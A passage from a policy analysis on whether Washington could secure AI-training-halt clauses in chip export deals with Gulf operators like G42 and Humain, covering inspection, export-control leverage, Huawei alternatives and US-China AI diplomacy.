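The main difference is whether Washington can compel the operator to hand over its records. An American company has staff and assets in the United States, so Congress, a court or a federal agency can order it to produce them. To get records from G42 and Humain, Washington depends mostly on their consent and on its control over future chip sales. The table describes the position today, before any halt clause exists.

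| | American-run site in the UAE | Site run by G42 | Site run by Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could look now | The company itself; BIS through end-use checks | BIS through end-use checks; US partners, if G42's monitoring system works as described | BIS through end-use checks |
| On what authority | US law over the company; Emirati consent for visits | G42's promises and Emirati consent | Secret licence conditions and Saudi consent |
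| Evidence of training | Full job logs for the company's own work, less for customers' work | G42's logs, if it shares them | Humain's logs, if it shares them |
| What the state could withhold | Entry to the site; data that local law protects | Entry, job logs and government work | Entry, job logs and government work |

Microsoft can see more of what G42 does than most outsiders can, through its seat on G42's board and their joint compliance committee. There is no public evidence that this includes access to the logs of G42's own training runs. BIS could make access to such logs at a Humain site a condition of the next licence.

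But an American operator such as OpenAI might want to finish a training run as much as G42 would, and the Chinese government would not accept the operator's word that training had stopped. A halt between the United States and China would need inspectors at American-run sites as well as Gulf-run ones, and both countries would have to trust them.

The UAE has already accepted intrusive inspections under the nuclear Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia's nuclear agreement doesn't require the protocol, and Riyadh might resist giving data-centre inspectors similar rights.

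Government sites would be the hardest to inspect in either country. A military data centre holds secrets unrelated to a halt. Since the Iranian strikes of March 2026, a government could also reasonably treat the locations and power supplies of civilian sites as military secrets. Inspectors could offer to keep their measurements at the site and report only whether it had passed, but they would still need to enter to install the meter.

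## Why would a Gulf government agree, and what could the United States do if it refused?

A Gulf government would have reason to accept a halt clause if it wanted the next generation of American chips and if the clause applied only when American and Chinese developers also had to stop. If it refused, Washington's leverage would come mostly from withholding chips the government still wanted, which could delay its AI plans for years. But installed chips keep working without their supplier, so Washington could do little about a training run on a cluster that a Gulf company already operates.

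### What the United States could withhold

The table estimates how soon each measure would hurt a data centre that a Gulf company already runs.

| What Washington could withhold | How it would do so | When the data centre would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | BIS refuses licences or ends an approval | After a year or more, as competitors install faster chips |
| Spare parts | BIS refuses licences for replacements | Gradually, over a year or more |
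| Software support | BIS restricts updates and engineers' help | Weeks or months, mainly through unrepaired security flaws |
| American operators' services | An order to the American company | Within days, but only for the services that company provides |
| Trade status | BIS moves the country to a less favoured group | At the next purchase |

Refusing new chips would most hurt the companies that have received the fewest. QAI would have almost none. If BIS refused Humain's Vera Rubin order, Humain would have about 6,000 B300s, which would take more than six months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. G42 would feel the loss later. The Middle East Institute points out that new generations of chips quickly overtake older ones, and a company stuck with old chips would pay more for electricity than its competitors for the same computation.

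A recent case suggests that threats to future supply can work quickly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300 chips in Indonesia as BIS tightened its rules in November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. But the chips would not have been available until 2027, so Moonshot did not have to give up a working cluster.

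Withholding spare parts would take longer to have an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had ruined a chip, which is a pessimistic assumption, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, a site that started with 35,000 GB300s and received no replacements would still have about 29,000 after two years, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 40 days instead of 33. Failed switches or cooling pumps could cause more trouble, because a single failure can stop a whole rack, but an operator that expected a dispute could stock up on them.

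Withdrawing software support would also take effect slowly. Nvidia's drivers and libraries would keep running after Nvidia stopped updating them, and much of the other software for training models is open source. The operator would gradually lose protection against newly discovered security flaws and might struggle to run new kinds of models. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If that is right, the company could not remotely shut down a cluster in Riyadh, even if Washington ordered it to.

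American operators could act much faster, since Washington could order them to end a training job within hours. Washington could also tell American companies to stop providing cloud services or AI models to a Gulf company that refused to halt. The training cluster could still keep running, though, while the company's customers, which might include hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the training, would suffer within days.

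President Trump has put this source of pressure in doubt for other reasons. On 20 November 2026 he said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also threatened those companies with a "tremendous tax", though *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026) reports that no such policy is in force and that he had not discussed it with officials beforehand. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) calls the threat a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Yet the Qatari deal, which Commerce announced three days later, sets aside most of its chips for American operators. If Trump forced American operators out of the Gulf, local companies would probably run more of the sites, and Washington would lose its quickest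 way of stopping a training run there.

As a broader measure, BIS could change the UAE's trade status by moving it back to Country Group D:4. A wide range of Emirati companies would then need licences for sensitive goods. That might persuade the government to pressure G42, but it would punish many companies for the conduct of one. Washington could be more selective in Saudi Arabia. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke a Saudi licence for a specific product or user.

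The most severe step against one company would be adding it to the Entity List, because BIS could then require a licence for nearly all American goods and software going to it, including spare parts and updates. The listing would not switch off chips the company already had.

### What the Gulf states could use in return

The UAE owns part of the industry that a halt would restrict. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investor, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. The size of its stakes is mostly unknown. EnterpriseAM reports that Anthropic filed for a public share sale in October and that no Gulf investor holds the 5 per cent stake that the filing would have had to disclose.

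A stake that small gives MGX little say over whether Anthropic trains a model. MGX matters more as a source of money for the next funding round, though a company that can sell shares to the public depends less on any one investor. The investments also affect Abu Dhabi's interest in a halt, because a halt by every developer would probably lower the value of MGX's shares, while one limited to Gulf companies would leave it largely unchanged.

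The UAE's largest promise to Washington is also financial, a commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which the White House announced in March 2025. That is about $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, so the total probably includes investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway. The UAE could slow the spending if Washington pressed it over a halt, and American companies hoping for the money would complain to the White House. But the US government can freeze what the UAE has already invested in the country, such as Core42's data centre in New York, which is being expanded from 18 to 60 MW.

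The war with Iran has made the UAE harder for Washington to punish. American forces use its Al Dhafra air base, and Iran has attacked data centres there and in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it struck Amazon's site in Bahrain for helping American military intelligence. Gulf governments can therefore argue that hosting American computing has already brought attacks on them. They also rely on American air defence, so neither side could threaten the military relationship over a training run without risking much more than it might gain.

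Abu Dhabi also has a business tie to the president's family through Aryam Investment 1, a local company that bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, World Liberty Financial, in a $500 million deal. According to EnterpriseAM, Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the deal influenced chip approvals and said they would investigate if they won Congress. They have since won both chambers. Whatever an investigation finds, the tie may make Congress less willing to leave the terms of Emirati chip deals to the administration.

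### Chinese chips as an alternative

A Gulf buyer that rejected American terms would most likely turn to Huawei, whose individual chips are still less powerful than Nvidia's best. In September 2026 Huawei announced two new AI chips for 2027, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, both ahead of its original schedule. Based on published specifications, each offers less computing power than the best Nvidia chips already on sale, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

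Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking hundreds of chips into one system, and says it has shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers. These systems need more chips, power and connections to do the same work. The Gulf has cheap energy, so the extra electricity would matter less there than in most places.

Supply is a bigger problem than quality. Huawei has acknowledged that it can make only a limited number of chips, and American controls keep it from getting the best chipmaking equipment. Chinese customers also want the chips it makes. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 per cent of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, which would leave few chips to export unless production grew very quickly.

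The November 2026 rule may tighten supply further. BIS requires a licence for advanced chips manufactured abroad for Chinese companies. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a report that Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC have halted some shipments to Chinese customers, who may need to buy more from Huawei instead.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the American controls, so he had an interest in saying this. In the same interview he said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while they built up their own supply, which suggests that some buyers find the Chinese chips good enough.

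Huawei has begun selling its AI data-centre systems outside China and promised to equip a site in four to six months, ServerNews reported in March 2026 (*Huawei начала глобальные продажи своих ИИ-решений для ЦОД*). It had earlier tried to sell Ascend chips in the UAE while Washington was slow to approve sales of Nvidia's. Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project despite an American warning about using them (Stan 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*).

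The best public indication of the scale of such sales is Huawei's bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt, which Stan reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). Commerce approved about 17 times as many GB300s for Humain alone. Even if each Ascend chip were as fast as an H100, the Egyptian order would take almost four years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, though only about two weeks for 10^24 FLOP. So a Gulf state that turned to Huawei could fairly easily train above a halt's compute threshold if the threshold were low, but it would struggle to train anything near the largest models.

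The State Department responded to the Egyptian bid by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. For a Gulf government, a Chinese offer may be most useful for getting better American terms. Accepting it would be risky, because G42 and Humain have both promised to avoid Huawei equipment, and a company that broke the promise could lose its American supply before it had enough Chinese chips to replace it. AMD's and Qualcomm's chips also need American approval, so a Gulf buyer could not use them to avoid American controls.

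A Gulf state can also get Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes free Chinese models as something a chip-based American strategy may struggle to counter. Free models make a halt easier to accept, since a Gulf company could keep running and adapting them. They also make the clause less useful if China stays out of the halt, because Chinese developers would keep releasing better ones.

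### Where the US government stands on slowing AI

The Trump administration does not support a halt, so it has no present reason to ask a Gulf buyer for a halt clause. Fears of catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September 2026 meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *Under human control*, 2026). Trump's officials were more flexible. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the same day that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

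CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced a channel for discussing AI safety, and that talks on trade and military matters were continuing. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, Bessent described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents, and did not list a limit on training (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

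On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

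"Joint guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a training limit, and Trump's other statements suggest he would oppose a limit. He has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China to lead, so an agreement that also bound China would answer part of his objection. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

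At home, the administration relies on an accord that six AI companies signed voluntarily. On 3 December the White House met the companies and set deadlines for them to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could eventually help verify a halt at American sites, but none of these steps limits the size of a training run.

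Congress may take a different view after January. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". Her call does not establish her party's position, and Trump could veto a bill that required a pause. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that some lawmakers also want to add chip-control bills to the annual defence act. That act usually passes, so a halt condition would be more likely to become law as part of it than as a separate bill.

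### Should Washington ask now?

The main argument for asking now is that the Gulf states still need most of the chips they plan to buy. The Middle East has about 1 GW of data-centre capacity, with another 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. The Middle East Institute estimates that 1 GW takes roughly 500,000 chips, so the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would need about 2.5 million. G42's approval was for 35,000. Needing so many more chips gives Gulf governments good reason to accept a training-halt condition that might never apply.

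Now is also an unusually good time for the United States to ask. BIS has yet to write most of the Qatari licences, and G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027. Each delivery after that leaves the recipient with more chips it can use even if Washington objects. As long as a halt looks unlikely, a Gulf government will probably ask for little in return for promising to join one. If the United States and China were close to agreeing on a halt, the recipient would be giving up more by making the same promise, and it would bargain harder.

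The arguments against the clause are serious. It would be one-sided, since a Gulf company would accept a duty to halt training years before any American developer had one. The United States has no law that would let it stop AI training at home, so the promise would come from the party with fewer chips and less influence over when a halt began. The model clause reduces this problem by taking effect only after American and Chinese bans, but a Gulf recipient would have no vote on those bans.

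Gulf governments may object even more to giving Washington a say over their own AI. They are spending heavily to gain more control over the technology, and Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes this as growing autonomy that "no single external power can fully gatekeep". A halt clause is a form of gatekeeping. The UAE stepped back from buying the F-35 partly over restrictions of this kind, but it did accept a permanent ban on making nuclear fuel.

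A refusal could push buyers toward China, but the evidence on Huawei's supply suggests that this risk is small for the largest clusters today. The risk will grow if Chinese production does. Demanding a halt clause would also use up some of Washington's bargaining power, so it might have to accept weaker terms on keeping chips away from China, a goal both parties in Congress care about far more.

The clause might not last, either. A future administration could drop it, perhaps in return for an investment, as easily as BIS exempted G42 from licensing in July. A buyer that expected this would readily agree to the clause and not prepare to halt training.

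On balance, asking Qatar and Saudi Arabia now would be worthwhile if the clause applied only if both the United States and China had a ban. That condition would address the Gulf's best objection, and Washington would lose little if they refused, since it could still sell the chips on existing terms. The larger obstacle is that the administration opposes a halt, so it would have to ask friendly governments to prepare for something Trump says he doesn't want. By the time an administration wants a halt, the recipients may already have most of the chips they need.

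### Three ways a halt could begin

In the first case, the United States and China both ban large training runs, and other countries join them. This is the only one of the three cases in which Washington would invoke the model clause, and the one in which a Gulf state would have the best reasons to comply. Its main competitors would have stopped, and it could go on selling computing power for running models. Neither of the two countries that make leading AI chips would want to supply a country that ignored their agreement, so turning to Huawei would no longer help.

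The recipient would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because a developer that trained in secret could catch up while the leaders were paused. But cheating would risk losing both suppliers and angering both great powers, and American-run sites on the recipient's territory would have stopped anyway. A small state that depends on the United States for its defence would probably comply if it thought inspectors would catch it cheating.

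The clause would mainly save time in this case. Without it, Washington and Beijing could still press the UAE to join, and they might well succeed. But if the talks took 90 days, a site with 35,000 GB300s could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The clause would require the recipient to stop within a day of the notice.

If the United States halted alone, the model clause would not apply, because it depends on China also imposing a ban. Even if Washington had negotiated a clause it could invoke by itself, a Gulf government would have little reason to honour it. Chinese developers would pull ahead while G42 and Humain paused training, and the clause would look like a way to protect American companies. Gulf governments might comply for a few months to keep their chip supply, then look for ways out.

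Washington could still forbid OpenAI to train models in Abu Dhabi or on chips rented from Humain. But Gulf companies could train their own models, and developers from other countries could rent Gulf chips. A unilateral halt could also weaken export controls, because Nvidia would sell less at home and would press for permission to sell more overseas. Trump's objection that rules help China applies most directly to a unilateral halt, so one is very unlikely under his administration.

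In the last case, other countries, perhaps including China, agree to a halt without the United States. No American official would send a notice to stop training, so a halt clause in an American chip deal would have no effect. Washington might even encourage the Gulf to keep training, and the American-run sites there would continue. A Gulf government that stopped would gain some goodwill from the countries in the agreement but lose business to neighbours that stayed out.

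Those countries could apply some pressure themselves. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to withhold what chipmakers need from them, but they could hardly cut off the Gulf without confronting the United States, which would be buying the same chips. China could refuse to sell Huawei chips, though if Chinese developers needed fewer chips for training, Huawei might have more to export unless the agreement forbade it. A Gulf state might sign a declaration of support, as Bahrain did in November with the Paris call, which the United States and China did not sign, but it would be unlikely to give up a large training run.
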